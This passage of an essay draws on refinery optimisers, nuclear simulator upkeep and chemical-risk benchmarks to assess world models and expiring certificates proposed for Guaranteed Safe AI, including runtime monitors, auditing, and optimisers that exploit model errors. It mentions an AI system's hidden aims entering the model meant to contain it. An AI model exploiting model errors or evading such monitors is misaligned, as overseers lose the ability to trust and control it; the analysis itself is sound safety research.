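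An implausible value is harder to spot in a large model, because many parameters are much less familiar than a floor area and several can compensate for the same error.

### A thousand optimiser runs at a Brazilian refinery

Câmara, Quelhas and Pinto (2016), in *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems*, studied two commercial real-time optimisers, software that automatically recalibrates a large model. The optimisers came from different vendors and ran on crude distillation units at two Brazilian refineries. Most of the results are for one optimiser, which they call Tool A. Its steady-state model had about 100,000 equations, and the tool ran 1,000 times in three months, or roughly once every two hours.

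In each run, the optimiser first adjusts the model's parameters to fit measurements averaged over a recent window, typically an hour. It then uses the adjusted model to calculate the most profitable operating targets. This assumes that the model has no structural error, so the adjustable parameters can account for every difference between the model and the plant.

It also assumes that the plant is steady, and the software must check this before each run. Its main statistical test compares the variation between successive readings with the variation over the whole period. A signal that is gradually climbing varies a lot overall but little from one reading to the next. Tool A lets the user set a minimum for the variation between readings, and a high minimum makes almost any signal pass as steady. Câmara and colleagues compared the original test with the version using the users' settings on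 23 days of data from eight instruments. The original test almost never found the signals steady, while the users' version almost always did. The original test was too strict, partly because successive readings were correlated, but the lenient settings sometimes let the optimiser fit its steady model to a plant that was still changing.

The fitting step failed to converge in 40.3 percent of the runs. When it did converge, the parameters changed far more than the plant could have. Eleven of them specified how much of the crude oil boils in each temperature range. The refinery changed its crude about once a week, yet many of these parameters commonly differed by as much as 20 percent between successive estimates about an hour and a half apart. Because the software estimated each parameter independently, neighbouring values could also combine into a boiling profile that makes no physical sense.

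The users had set upper and lower limits on these parameters, and the estimates often reached those limits. Câmara and colleagues argue that such limits don't remove the error, because when one parameter reaches its limit, the fitting procedure changes others instead. They describe the adjusted parameters as mathematical tools for absorbing any disagreement between the model and the measurements. An engineer who sees such a parameter change therefore can't tell whether the plant has drifted.

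The economic results were also poor. The optimiser predicted a higher profit after every successful run, which was guaranteed because it searches for the highest profit in its own model, but the median predicted gain was only 0.01 percent. Câmara and colleagues then compared each prediction with the profit the software calculated at the start of the next run, after the plant had responded. The median difference was negative, so profit usually fell short of the prediction. They conclude that some of the changes were useless variation caused by noise and might have lowered profit.

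This doesn't prove that the optimiser lost money overall. A plant can earn less than predicted and still earn more than before, and the same imperfect model calculated both profits. The comparison also doesn't include a period with the optimiser switched off. Campos and colleagues report one that does for a different Petrobras unit, a catalytic cracker, where the company estimated an average gain of 12 US cents a barrel with its optimiser on. But operators there accepted only about 60 percent of the successful runs, so people were filtering the results.

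It is also unclear how much of the trouble at the distillation unit came from errors in the model's structure. Câmara and colleagues say the method fails when the structure is wrong, but they doubt that this is always the main problem. Noise, wrong values for fixed parameters, weak numerical methods and mistaken judgements that the plant was steady could all contribute, and they overlap too much to separate with confidence. In his later doctoral thesis, *Técnicas de Identificação Voltadas para a Otimização de Processos em Tempo Real* (2018), Câmara found that adjusting measurements to fit a model can go wrong even when the model is rigorous and the measurements are adequate.

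### Monitors and expiring certificates for AI

Experience with plants shows that the runtime monitor and the expiring certificate that Dalrymple and colleagues propose can both help against drift. It also shows what they need in order to work.

The monitor has to sound its alarm before the error reaches the certificate's limit. The first alarm in the temperature example does not, even though three standard deviations is an ordinary setting. A certificate's designers should therefore state how much model error it allows, how fast that error could grow and how long the monitor would take to detect it. If the monitor is too slow, they can improve the sensors or build a larger margin into the proof.

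An early alarm also permits a milder response than a shutdown. When the error reaches 1 °C, half of the allowed 2 °C, the operators could reduce production and look for the cause, which would avoid the risks of an unnecessary restart. Similarly, they could withdraw an AI controller's permission for its riskiest actions before taking away its control altogether.

An expiry date provides some protection against drift that the monitor can't see, provided that somebody knows how fast the drift could be. If engineers can show at renewal that the model's error is below 0.5 °C, and that it grows by no more than 0.2 °C a day, the certificate can last

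(2 − 0.5) ÷ 0.2 = 7.5 days

Periodic renewal works well for fouling, which is gradual, but not for altered equipment, because a contractor can install a bypass the day after the renewal. The certificate should therefore also lapse whenever someone changes the equipment or brings in a feed outside the listed range. An update to software that an AI system uses could have the same effect.

Renewal helps only if somebody first checks the model against the plant. If engineers then recalibrate the model, they need a new proof unless the old one already covers the whole range of likely parameter values. The refinery would have needed a new proof roughly every two hours, or one covering a range wide enough for jumps of 20 percent. If a certificate had lapsed whenever the fitting step failed, the backup controller would have taken over in about two runs out of five.

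Recalibration also shouldn't count as a successful check just because the new model fits. In the drain line example, the fit was perfect. Certifiers could hold back some measurements from different operating conditions and test the recalibrated model on those. They could also refuse renewal if a parameter has moved further than its physical meaning allows. Both checks would have caught the tank whose floor appeared to shrink. These checks would be harder to apply to a learned world model, because most of its parameters have no known physical meaning.

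The controller may speed up the drift. A furnace that runs hotter to produce more may foul its tubes faster, so the drift rate engineers measured under the old controller isn't an upper limit for the new one. If the rate in the example doubled to 0.4 °C a day, the certificate would be valid for less than four days. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create new situations, which would be the same problem on a much larger scale. Engineers have years of records on how fast furnaces foul, but nobody has such records on how people, companies and other AI systems will adapt to an AI system they haven't met yet, so it is hard to say how soon its certificate should expire.

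The best protection against drift is a world model that already allows for the change. The tank model that covers a blocked outlet stays valid however badly the outlet pump wears, because a worn pump still removes more liquid than a blocked outlet. Similarly, a model that covers any level of aggression from other drivers stays valid when they grow more aggressive, but the car has to drive more cautiously from the first day.

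## The cost of keeping a model faithful

A sufficiently cautious world model can stay valid through most changes to a plant, but few companies would accept the lost production. With a less cautious model, somebody has to keep correcting it for as long as the plant runs. The cost has five main parts:

| Cost | What the money pays for | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Equations, parameters and code | Once, until the company replaces the model |
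| Testing against the plant | Instruments, measurements, trials and experiments | At the start, and again after significant changes |
| Updating | Finding out what has changed and altering the model | Whenever the equipment, feed or product changes |
| Re-approval | Documents for reviewers, and the reviewers' time | After a significant change to the model |
| Skilled staff | People who know both the plant and the model | Every year, even when little changes |

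Only building the model is close to a one-time cost. Most of the other costs are largely wages, so they overlap with staff costs, but a company that needs three weeks of modelling a year still has to keep someone available who can do it.

### What upkeep costs in nuclear power

Nuclear power has the best public figures because American agencies have to estimate how much work their rules create. The rule on training simulators, reproduced by FindLaw, requires plant owners to test a simulator's performance throughout its life. In the NRC's *Final Rule Regulatory Analysis* for an early-2000s change to that rule, staff assumed that matching the simulator to a new reactor core takes 240 hours of development and 80 hours of testing. They expected two such updates in four years, which averages 160 hours a year for one part of one simulator. They also assumed 8 hours to diagnose, correct and retest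 a single fault, and 480 hours to revise a test programme. Staff made these assumptions to compare policy options, so the figures indicate only the rough scale of the work.

Much of the earlier effort went into tests and reports of doubtful value. The old rule required owners to retest a quarter of the simulator's full training capability every year, including thousands of malfunctions. The NRC estimated that each owner would save 160 hours a year by dropping duplicate tests, and three staff-months by no longer preparing the routine report. The NRC's *Final OMB Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 55, Operators' Licenses* (2022) still estimates 44 hours a year at each power site just for keeping simulator test records.

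Re-approving the accident models behind emergency cooling is expensive. The NRC estimates that submitting a new realistic model takes 2,500 hours and submitting a modified one takes 1,750. At the $300 an hour used in the NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 50*, that is $750,000 and $525,000. Both figures cover only the information that the regulator collects, so the analysis and experiments cost extra. The ratio matters more than the amounts, as submitting a modified model takes 70 percent as much work as submitting a new one.

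The NRC also expects 52 reports a year of significant changes or errors in these models, at 20 hours each. One error in a vendor's code can affect every plant that uses it, so several reports can stem from the same error.

Experiments cost far more than any of this, and governments paid for many of them. LOFT was a small reactor in Idaho, about one-fiftieth the size of a commercial one, in which engineers deliberately caused cooling accidents. According to the OECD LOFT Project (1990), the reactor cost $50 million a year to run, almost regardless of how many tests the engineers did. After the American government began preparing to close the reactor, ten countries eventually joined a programme of eight more tests with an agreed budget of $91.21 million, or about $11 million a test in 1980s dollars.

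The results of such experiments remain valid because the behaviour of steam and water doesn't change, but engineers later need to test different things. American officials planned LOFT in 1962 for a single test in which a reactor would lose its coolant flow at full power. By the time it opened in 1976, they needed it to test emergency cooling after large pipe breaks. The Three Mile Island accident then showed how poorly engineers understood small breaks, and the OECD LOFT Project reports a further 25 tests of small breaks and other long accidents. A company or government that closes its test facility after the first successful programme may therefore need it again.

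### Refineries and chemical plants

No similar rule requires a refinery to keep its predictive controller or optimiser accurate, so companies record the cost of upkeep in their internal budgets. Vendors publish figures, but they are selling the software or the maintenance. Reliable figures are hard to find for the annual cost of maintaining one of these models or the number of changes a typical plant makes in a year.

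The figures on how fast controllers lose their benefit give a rough estimate of what upkeep is worth. Suppose a new controller earns B a year and pays for itself within a year, so it cost at most B to build. Suppose too that without upkeep its benefit falls steadily to half over three years. The loss then averages B ÷ 4 a year, so upkeep that prevented all of it would be worth at least a quarter of the building cost every year. Many companies seem to spend less than this, judging by how many controllers they abandon.

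### An illustrative sum

The numbers in this example are invented and don't describe a real plant. Suppose a company makes 200 changes a year to one process unit, such as replacing a pump or adding a pipe. One change in ten affects something that the model represents, and each of those takes 40 hours to update and retest:

200 × 1/10 × 40 = 800 hours a year

The NRC counts 1,460 working hours in a full-time year, so this is a little over half of one engineer's time. It is also close to the 900 hours a year that the NRC estimates for updating an operating reactor's written safety analysis report. Someone also has to review all 200 changes to find the 20 that matter, which adds 200 hours at an hour each. Without that review, the model could easily end up missing a drain line.

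The 800 hours assume that an engineer can update one part of the model and leave the rest alone. Plants often recycle material and use one stream to heat another, so a new heat exchanger may change the temperature in a tower, which changes the load on a condenser. Suppose the model has ten parts, and that the 40 hours consist of 10 to update a part and 30 to retest it. If each change forces engineers to retest other parts too, the cost rises quickly:

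| Parts retested after each change | Hours per change | Hours per year | Full-time engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 800 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 130 | 2,600 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 310 | 6,200 | 4.2 |

In the last row, a company with three engineers would fall further behind every year, although each of them was doing good work.

The company could save time by retesting the whole model once a quarter. That takes 1,400 hours a year, 200 for updates and 1,200 for testing. But if the equipment changes at regular intervals, the first change comes about 18 days into each quarter, so a certificate that lapses when the equipment changes would be valid only about a fifth of the time.

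A better way to save work is to agree on limits for what passes between the parts. If the tank's model allows any net inflow up to 0.10 cubic metres a second, engineers can replace the pump without retesting the tank, as long as the new pump keeps within that limit. They give up some of the tank's usable volume in return for less upkeep. This works best when the parts interact through a few measurable quantities.

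### When proof is a one-time cost, and when models can be reused

Some supporters of formal proof describe it as work that only has to be done once, which is right when the design is fixed and every copy matches it. A computer may need hours to prove that a chip's division circuit is correct, but the proof then holds however many chips the manufacturer makes. A proof about the tank also stays valid forever as a statement about the model. But if the real unit changes in a relevant way every 18 days, the company needs either a new proof about 20 times a year or one that already covers the changes.

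Rerunning the proof may take less work than checking the model against the plant. If the old method of proof still works, a computer can repeat it overnight. Engineers still have to find out how the plant has changed and whether the new model covers those changes, because a proof can't establish either.

The second claim is about reuse. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the case that developers can use the same world model and safety specification for one AI system after another. The cost is then spread over time, which gives companies less reason to evade the safety measures. Suppose a model costs B hours to build and U hours a year to maintain, and a company uses it for T years to certify n controllers a year. Ignoring the checks specific to each controller,

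cost per controller = B ÷ (n × T) + U ÷ n

Using the model for longer spreads out the hours spent building it but doesn't reduce the yearly upkeep. Suppose the model takes 10,000 hours to build, also an invented figure, and is used for ten years. With one new controller a year, the work per controller is 1,800 hours if upkeep takes 800 hours a year, and 7,200 if upkeep takes 6,200. With four controllers a year, these figures fall to 450 and 1,800. The claim is therefore strongest where AI systems change quickly and their surroundings change slowly. It is weaker if each new controller takes the plant into conditions where nobody has tested the model, because the company then has to run more tests.

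Test results carry over well from one plant to another when the physics is the same. *2D/3D Program Work Summary Report*, by Damerell and Simons, describes how three countries divided up a set of large experiments on pipe breaks. Germany built and ran one test facility and Japan two, while the United States supplied advanced instruments and compared its computer code with the results. All three could use the findings for their own reactors. But pipe layout, valve condition and the fuel in the core are specific to each plant, so its owner has to keep checking them.

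### AI as the model builder

The best reply to these figures is that they describe human labour, and AI will soon write and maintain the models much more cheaply. ARIA acted on a version of this argument when it moved its £18 million from machine learning to modelling and proof tools. It plans to open-source the tools so that AI companies can train their systems on them. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple pointed out that a small trusted proof checker gives feedback that is hard for an AI system to cheat, because a proof has to cover every case, whereas a program might pass a few tests by luck or trickery.

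This is a good reason to expect proofs to become easier to produce. But the checker can't provide feedback on whether a model matches a plant, so an AI system trained on its feedback could become excellent at proofs without getting better at finding a forgotten drain line.

Recent studies suggest that AI can already do much of the desk work. In *CRAFTS*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) divided the job of building a chemical-process simulation among seven AI roles, three of them specially trained. Ordinary software checked the work between stages, and the system could attempt only a limited number of repairs. It completed 75 of 82 test tasks (91.5 percent). In the same workflow, GPT-5 mini completed 54.9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 45.1 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 28.0 percent. These are not their makers' most capable models, so the gap may be a poor guide to what the best general systems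 can do.

Repairs also help in other kinds of engineering simulation. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents succeeded on the first attempt in 85.4 percent of tasks that used finite-element models, which divide an object into small pieces. With retries, 97.8 percent of 1,369 runs succeeded.

Neither success rate measures agreement with real equipment. In CRAFTS, success means that the model passed the software's checks and the solver found an acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues also compared the connections between units with those in a reference model, where a score of 1 means a perfect match. Their own system scored 0.782. Their imitation of an earlier system completed 76.8 percent of the tasks but scored only 0.289 for connections. Even if every failed task scored zero, the completed ones averaged no more than 0.38. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since a process can reasonably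 be built in more than one way. But a model can run without connections that the reference has, and a missing connection is the kind of structural error that made the tank model dangerous.

Automatic repair has a similar weakness. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) warns that an AI system's correction can break parts of a simulation that already worked, and that errors can go unnoticed because the simulation still runs to the end. *AutoSAM* (2026), which describes AI agents that write input files for a nuclear reactor code, notes that errors in those files can make safety margins look larger than they are. Liang and Groll (2026), in *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, still want an expert to supervise their agent, partly because it oversimplifies and makes calculation errors.

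These tools will probably keep improving, but even perfect ones would leave the measurements that have to be taken at the plant. In the illustrative sum, suppose that 15 of the 30 hours spent retesting each part go on desk work and the other 15 on these measurements. If AI removes 90 percent of the desk work, including the updates, the lowest total falls from 800 hours a year to 350, and the total when every change affects all ten parts falls from 6,200 to 3,320. Removing all the desk work would still leave 300 and 3,000 hours of measurement.

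AI could reduce some of the plant work too, by choosing the most informative measurements or finding evidence in old maintenance records. But someone still has to install the sensors, time how long the inlet valve takes to close, and occasionally pay for an experiment under accident conditions. Better software would have saved little of LOFT's $50 million a year, which paid for keeping a reactor and its staff ready.

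Human review also limits the savings from using AI to build models. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* rejects fully automated world modelling because an AI system's mistakes or hidden aims could enter the model that is supposed to contain it. Ammann wants AI to suggest parts of the model and look for counterexamples, while human experts remain able to audit the result. If AI makes models ten times as large, the people who audit them may have more work than before.

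### Limits of technique and limits of budget

Neglected plant models are weak evidence that faithful models are impossible. Maintaining a predictive controller seems to be worth about a quarter of what it cost to build each year, and the methods are well known, yet many companies let their controllers decay. Budgets and staffing explain this better than any limit of modelling. Nuclear plant owners keep their simulators in use for decades because they need them to examine operators.

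A legal requirement doesn't guarantee good upkeep either. The NRC found that owners and vendors were continually making major changes to simulators, "often with minimal verification, validation, and documentation". Many of the resulting faults went unnoticed until trainees ran into them. The rule had made owners pay for tests, but the tests were better suited to new simulators than to ones that kept changing.

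Some gaps would remain with any plausible budget. In large-break tests at the LOFT test reactor, the fuel cooled early, an effect that seemed likely to matter much less in a full-size reactor. A larger test reactor would have reduced that doubt at enormous cost, but removing it would require breaking the main pipe of a working power station, which nobody will do. Researchers also can't plan a test for an effect that nobody has thought of, but they can pay for more sensors and more varied experiments, which make it more likely that such an effect will appear under safe conditions.

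Funding a model's upkeep may be a bigger problem for AI certification than it is at a refinery. A neglected predictive controller stops making money, and operators switch it off. An AI system with a neglected world model could keep making money for years while its certificate became less reliable, so its owner would have little reason to pay for upkeep. The certifier would have to give the owner a reason, for example by suspending the certificate whenever the owner misses a scheduled test against the real system.

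## Overconfidence in models among the people who use them

A well-maintained model can still cause an accident if people are overconfident in it, meaning that they trust it more than its validation supports. Overconfidence and model error can each occur without the other.

Suppose one model of the storage tank can be wrong by 50 centimetres. The operators know this, so they stop filling at a predicted 3.2 metres, and the real level stays well below the 4-metre limit. Another model is accurate to 5 centimetres as long as the outlet is open. Its users fill the tank to a predicted 3.9 metres, the outlet blocks, and the tank overflows. The more accurate model leads to the spill because people rely on it in a condition that nobody has tested.

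Researchers can measure overconfidence by comparing the error people expect with the error they get. An engineer is overconfident, however good the model is, if ranges meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time contain it only 60 percent of the time. A team working alone will rarely discover its own overconfidence. Most of the evidence comes from exercises in which several teams analysed the same case.

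### Reactor experiments that many teams calculated

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI International Standard Problems (ISP)* (2000) describes a series of exercises, begun in the early 1970s, in which teams from several countries use computer codes to simulate the same experiment and the organisers compare the results with the measurements. The teams know the measurements beforehand in open exercises but not in blind ones.

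Several teams using the same code often got different results. After many such exercises, D'Auria (1990) named this the "user effect" in *Outline of User effect on Codes Predictions*.

| Experiment | Blind entries | Informed entries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of feedwater, Italy | 17 | 4 | Blind entries generally missed the cooling flow after emergency feedwater started; later runs helped explain why |
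| Reflooding of hot fuel, Britain | 7 | 3 | Blind entries varied widely, even with similar versions of one code; later runs were better |
| Small pipe break, France | 28 | 20 | The best blind entries predicted the overall behaviour well, but users of the same code disagreed widely; later runs were generally better |
| Small pipe break, Japan | None | 18 | Trends were right, but fuel temperatures and water levels were not accurate enough |
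| Molten metal on concrete, Germany | None | 7 | Predicted melt temperatures differed from the measurements and from each other |

The teams disagreed even though they knew the answer. In the Japanese exercise, users of the same code version got significantly different results because they set up the problem differently. In the German exercise, the teams overestimated how much flammable gas the melt would produce, although they already knew that more than half of the metal had splashed out early in the test.

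In exercises with both stages, results usually improved after the measurements were released. But this is weak evidence that the models got better, because some users may have simply tuned them to fit the measurements. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) warns that unrealistic parameter values can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. In addition, far fewer teams took part in the second stage of the Italian and British exercises, and those teams may not have been typical of the rest.

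A blind test can also make modellers look worse than they are if the experiment doesn't go as planned. In a Finnish experiment on natural circulation, a safety valve leaked, which the 15 institutions making blind predictions couldn't have known. Their later calculations improved partly because they included the leak.

A fairer test gives teams the conditions that the experimenters measured and withholds only the results. Nine institutions took such a test for a German experiment that heated a bundle of fuel rods until it melted. They predicted the heating quite well. But when water reached the hot rods at the end, the bundle released a lot of hydrogen. The codes generally could not predict this, even with accurate starting conditions, because they lacked some of the physics.

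Agreement between teams can also be misleading. For a French experiment on melting fuel, the organisers gave all 15 institutions the same formula for how well the insulation around the rods conducted heat. The formula underestimated the heat loss, so predictions that used it were too hot. Comparing the teams' predictions would not have exposed this error, because all the teams shared it.

### Choices that the result doesn't reveal

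Two competent users of the same code can get different answers. Suppose the lower half of the storage tank holds liquid at 20 °C and the upper half holds the same liquid at 80 °C. One user models the tank as a single well-mixed cell and calculates that liquid leaves the bottom at 50 °C. Another divides the tank into an upper and a lower cell and gets 20 °C at first. Both models conserve mass and energy, and both give the temperature to several decimal places.

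Reactor codes require many such choices. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, users have to represent three-dimensional equipment as a network of mostly one-dimensional zones. They also choose between formulas for the same phenomenon, estimate pressure losses, and sometimes shorten the time steps to get past numerical difficulties. The agency recommends documenting the model well enough for a reader to trace every figure to its source. But even if the documentation records that the user chose a single cell, readers may not notice that there should have been two.

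Some of these choices make the model better. Experienced users know where a code is weak and compensate for it in their inputs. In two experiments in a German containment building, the quality of the predictions depended on how much experience each team had with similar problems. This complicates validation, because if a skilled team gets good results when comparing a code with an experiment, those results are partly due to the team's skill. A less experienced team doesn't acquire that skill by buying the same code. A certificate that names only the software and its version therefore omits the user's skill, which affects the result.

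Many standard problems showed that newer codes had not brought the drastic reduction in the user effect that developers expected. Aksan et al. (1993) found in *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations* that some differences attributed to users have other causes, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that even the computer and the compiler can change the results.

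To measure the user effect cleanly, an exercise needs many users of a single code. *Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions* describes six users who calculated one natural-circulation test with five different codes. Only one code had two users, so most of the differences in the results could have come from either the users or the codes.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Experiments can settle disputes about reactor codes. Tanks at a chemical site burst too rarely for anyone to measure how often it happens, so companies and planning authorities rely on calculated estimates of the risk.

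An early European benchmark of such calculations, from about 1988 to 1990, used an ammonia store. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, a team of nuclear safety staff from the inspection company Vinçotte and safety staff from the chemical company Solvay aimed to compare methods, models, data and procedures, measure the uncertainties and find their origin. The team also hoped to reach a common understanding of the state of the art.

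About ten years later, experts still couldn't agree on the numbers. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes ASSURANCE, a project in which seven teams analysed another ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents and agreed on some assumptions. They could all visit the site, ask the staff questions and read the answers to the other teams' questions.

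Every team identified the most important hazards. Six of the teams then estimated how often each accident would happen. The organisers compared the results and asked for new estimates after setting common values for some inputs that the teams had interpreted differently, such as pipe lengths and the number of truck deliveries.

| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | After fixing more inputs |
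|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch discharge pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure at the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure at the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a pressurised storage tank | 26 | 33 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about pipes came from mundane differences in assumptions. For the 10-inch pipe, the teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and some counted only the hours when it was in use. Once everyone used 10 metres and 8,000 hours a year, their estimates nearly agreed. The organisers had chosen the length to make the estimates comparable, so the agreement doesn't show that the new figure was right for the real pipe.

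The truck results are more troubling. Lauridsen and colleagues write that the second round reduced the spread between the teams' estimates to roughly a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck unloading arm. Their figures show other exceptions, and the spread for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

For the unloading arm, one team's estimate was far above the others because the team had included a truck moving off by accident, a defective flange and a badly made connection. Published failure data covered only mechanical breakage of the arm, so the team had to guess the figures for these other causes. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic. Without that estimate, the highest is 40 times the lowest. But trucks do sometimes move off by accident, so the outlier may be closer to the truth than estimates that mostly reflect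 mechanical failure.

Nobody knows the true frequencies, but the spread limits how accurate the teams can have been. If two estimates of the same quantity differ by a factor of R, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of √R or more. The estimates for the truck unloading arm differed by a factor of 14,000, so if all the teams were estimating the same event, at least one competent team was wrong by a factor of about 118 or more.

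The teams sometimes modelled different events for the same scenario. For "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that the tank vanished and released all its ammonia at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one assumed that 40 percent of the roof failed. For a ship's tank leaking onto water, the teams disagreed about the physics, and their assumptions about how much of the ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8 to 60 percent. In calm weather, their estimates of how far a concentration that would kill 1 percent of people would reach ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

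The best evidence of overconfidence is an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, which Lauridsen and colleagues cite. The error ranges that individual teams gave were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. Each team had allowed for some uncertainty in its numbers, but apparently not for the different choices another competent team would have made. A wide spread alone wouldn't prove overconfidence, because every team might have admitted to being very unsure.

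This can happen without any carelessness. Suppose a team varies the uncertain inputs of its model and finds that the predicted temperature has a standard deviation of 50 °C. It reports a 95 percent range of about ±98 °C. Suppose too that the choices each team made in setting up its model shift the whole range by an amount with a standard deviation of 80 °C. The total is then

√(50² + 80²) ≈ 94 °C

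and the reported range contains the true temperature only about 70 percent of the time. As with the 59 runs in the American method for emergency cooling, more runs wouldn't help. In a doctoral thesis at Pisa, Kovtonyuk describes a further user effect in the uncertainty methods themselves. Somebody has to decide how uncertain each input is, and people decide differently.

### People who see only the answer

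The teams in these exercises built their own models and knew something about their weaknesses, but a planner or an operator often receives only the result. Under the French planning criteria, one ASSURANCE team's results for a burst pressurised tank would have put the boundary of the lethal zone at 570 metres and another's at 3,800 metres. A planner with only one of these reports would have seen a precise distance and a competent analysis, with no sign that other experts would have put the boundary elsewhere.

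Such errors don't always change the decision. For some of the calculations, the ASSURANCE organisers invented a dense population near the store to make differences easier to see. The teams' estimates of the number of people affected by an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch criterion would have allowed about 10, so every estimate put the risk above the limit. If the estimates had been closer to the limit, the verdict could have depended on which team did the calculation.

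Operators can also rely too much on what they learned from a model, as the Three Mile Island operators did with a rule that their training simulator could never show to be wrong. But other operators are sceptical, and those at the Brazilian catalytic cracker described earlier accepted only about 60 percent of their optimiser's successful runs.

An acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether operators trust a model appropriately. Suppose an optimiser or a digital twin makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad, and the operators accept 60. If all 60 are good, the operators can recognise bad advice. If 48 are good and 12 are bad, they accept 60 percent of each kind, which is no better than choosing at random. A survey that asks operators whether they trust a digital twin can't distinguish these cases, so a study of trust has to record what they do when the twin is wrong.

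Engineers can misjudge results for a similar reason. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency observed in 1998 that more and more people could run reactor codes but didn't understand their limits well enough to interpret the output. A newcomer with the manuals could set up an untested model of a whole power plant in a few weeks, a practice the agency discouraged. AI agents that set up simulations shorten that time, so more people will have results they can't judge.

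### A proof checked by machine, with assumptions checked by people

Certificates for AI systems could make this overconfidence worse. A computer can check every step of a proof, but people have to judge whether the world model's assumptions are true. Someone who reads that a system is "formally verified" may be as confident in the whole conclusion as in the proof, even though the conclusion also depends on those assumptions.

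The benchmarks show that careful calculation can produce a precise result from assumptions that other experts reject. They don't test how people react to proofs, so the claim that people would trust a certificate too much is still a guess, though a plausible one.

The main reply is that people can inspect a formal model's assumptions. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann argues that people can audit an explicit world model and specification, but not a list of principles used to train a chatbot, because it is unclear how those principles affect the chatbot's behaviour. She also argues that parties who don't trust each other could check the guarantees independently.

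ASSURANCE partly supports her. The teams stated their assumptions explicitly enough for the organisers to tabulate them, find the different pipe lengths and remove most of the disagreement about pipes. A formal model would have helped even more with "catastrophic rupture", because it would have to define the term by specifying how much ammonia escapes and how fast.

But the organisers were comparing several analyses, which made unusual assumptions easy to spot. An auditor with only one analysis might have read "length: 10 metres" without questioning it. Lauridsen and colleagues recommend reporting assumptions clearly so that authorities can evaluate them, but concede that reporting all of them is difficult. Modellers can't report assumptions they haven't noticed, as with the forgotten drain line.

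Openness also depends on who may read the model. The ASSURANCE teams' detailed reports stayed unpublished, partly because they referred to confidential documents. AI companies will have secrets too, and Ammann suggests that they could use zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. This could work well for a claim such as "this computer did no more than the permitted amount of training". But if the hidden data include the world model, outsiders who check the proof still can't audit the model's assumptions.

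Auditability is therefore an advantage, but someone still has to pay people with enough knowledge and time to do the audit, and preferably give them a second model for comparison.

### Blind tests, independent teams and printed limits

Blind tests are the best remedy where an experiment is possible, because they test the model and its users together. Certifiers could require the developer to freeze the world model, predict the outcome of a new experiment and submit an error range for each prediction. They should score the ranges as well as the predictions. If a team's 95 percent ranges for 20 independent quantities are well calibrated, there is less than a 2 percent chance that four or more of the measured values will fall outside them. Four misses would therefore be good evidence of overconfidence. Measurements from a single experiment are rarely independent, so certifiers would need several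 experiments.

They should also correct for surprises such as the leaking valve by giving the team the measured conditions, but still withhold the results. Even then, a blind test can't cover accidents that nobody will cause on purpose.

Independent teams can check a model where experiments can't. If two teams working independently each have a 20 percent chance of overlooking a tank's forgotten drain line, the chance that both overlook it is 4 percent. If both use the same outdated drawing, that chance could be close to 20 percent. Each team should inspect the equipment and choose its own assumptions before seeing the other's. Seven copies of one AI system wouldn't be seven independent teams, because they would probably overlook many of the same things.

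When the teams disagree, the certifier should trace each difference back to its cause rather than simply average the answers or discard the outlier. This is how, in ASSURANCE, the organisers learned most. If a difference remains, the certificate should cover the whole range of answers or state which assumption decides between them. A second team is expensive, so it makes most sense for systems that could do serious harm.

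Printing limits of use on the certificate is the easiest remedy, but probably the weakest on its own. For the tank, the certificate might state that it holds for a net inflow of up to 0.10 cubic metres a second and a response time of up to 180 seconds, and give the date when somebody last timed the valve. It could also name the assumption with the least evidence behind it. Readers would then be less likely to mistake a result about one model for a promise about the tank.

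The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns that even detailed guidelines can't replace training and experience. An operator in the middle of an upset is also unlikely to consult a certificate. Where a sensor can measure a quantity that has a certified limit, the runtime monitor should enforce that limit automatically.

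## When the system under test seeks out the model's errors

When operators run a plant by procedure, its model's predictions are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the average error is a fair guide to how far to trust them. An optimiser compares many possible plans in the model and picks the one with the best predicted result. If it searches widely enough, it tends to pick plans that the model overrates, even if nobody designed it to exploit the model's errors. A model that is accurate enough for a plant run by procedure may therefore be too poor to certify an optimiser on the same plant.

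### How much a search inflates the prediction

Suppose 100 plans would all earn the same real profit, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $1,000 a day. If an engineer picks a plan at random, the expected error is 0. If an optimiser picks the plan with the highest estimate, it picks the one with the largest of the 100 errors, which overestimates profit by about $2,500 a day on average. With 10,000 plans, the average overestimate is about $3,900 a day.

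Real plans differ in their true profits. If those profits also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans has an estimate about 3.5 above the average, and half of that is real. The search is worth doing, but the forecast is about 1.8 too high. A model can therefore help a plant make money even when it is too inaccurate to support a certificate.

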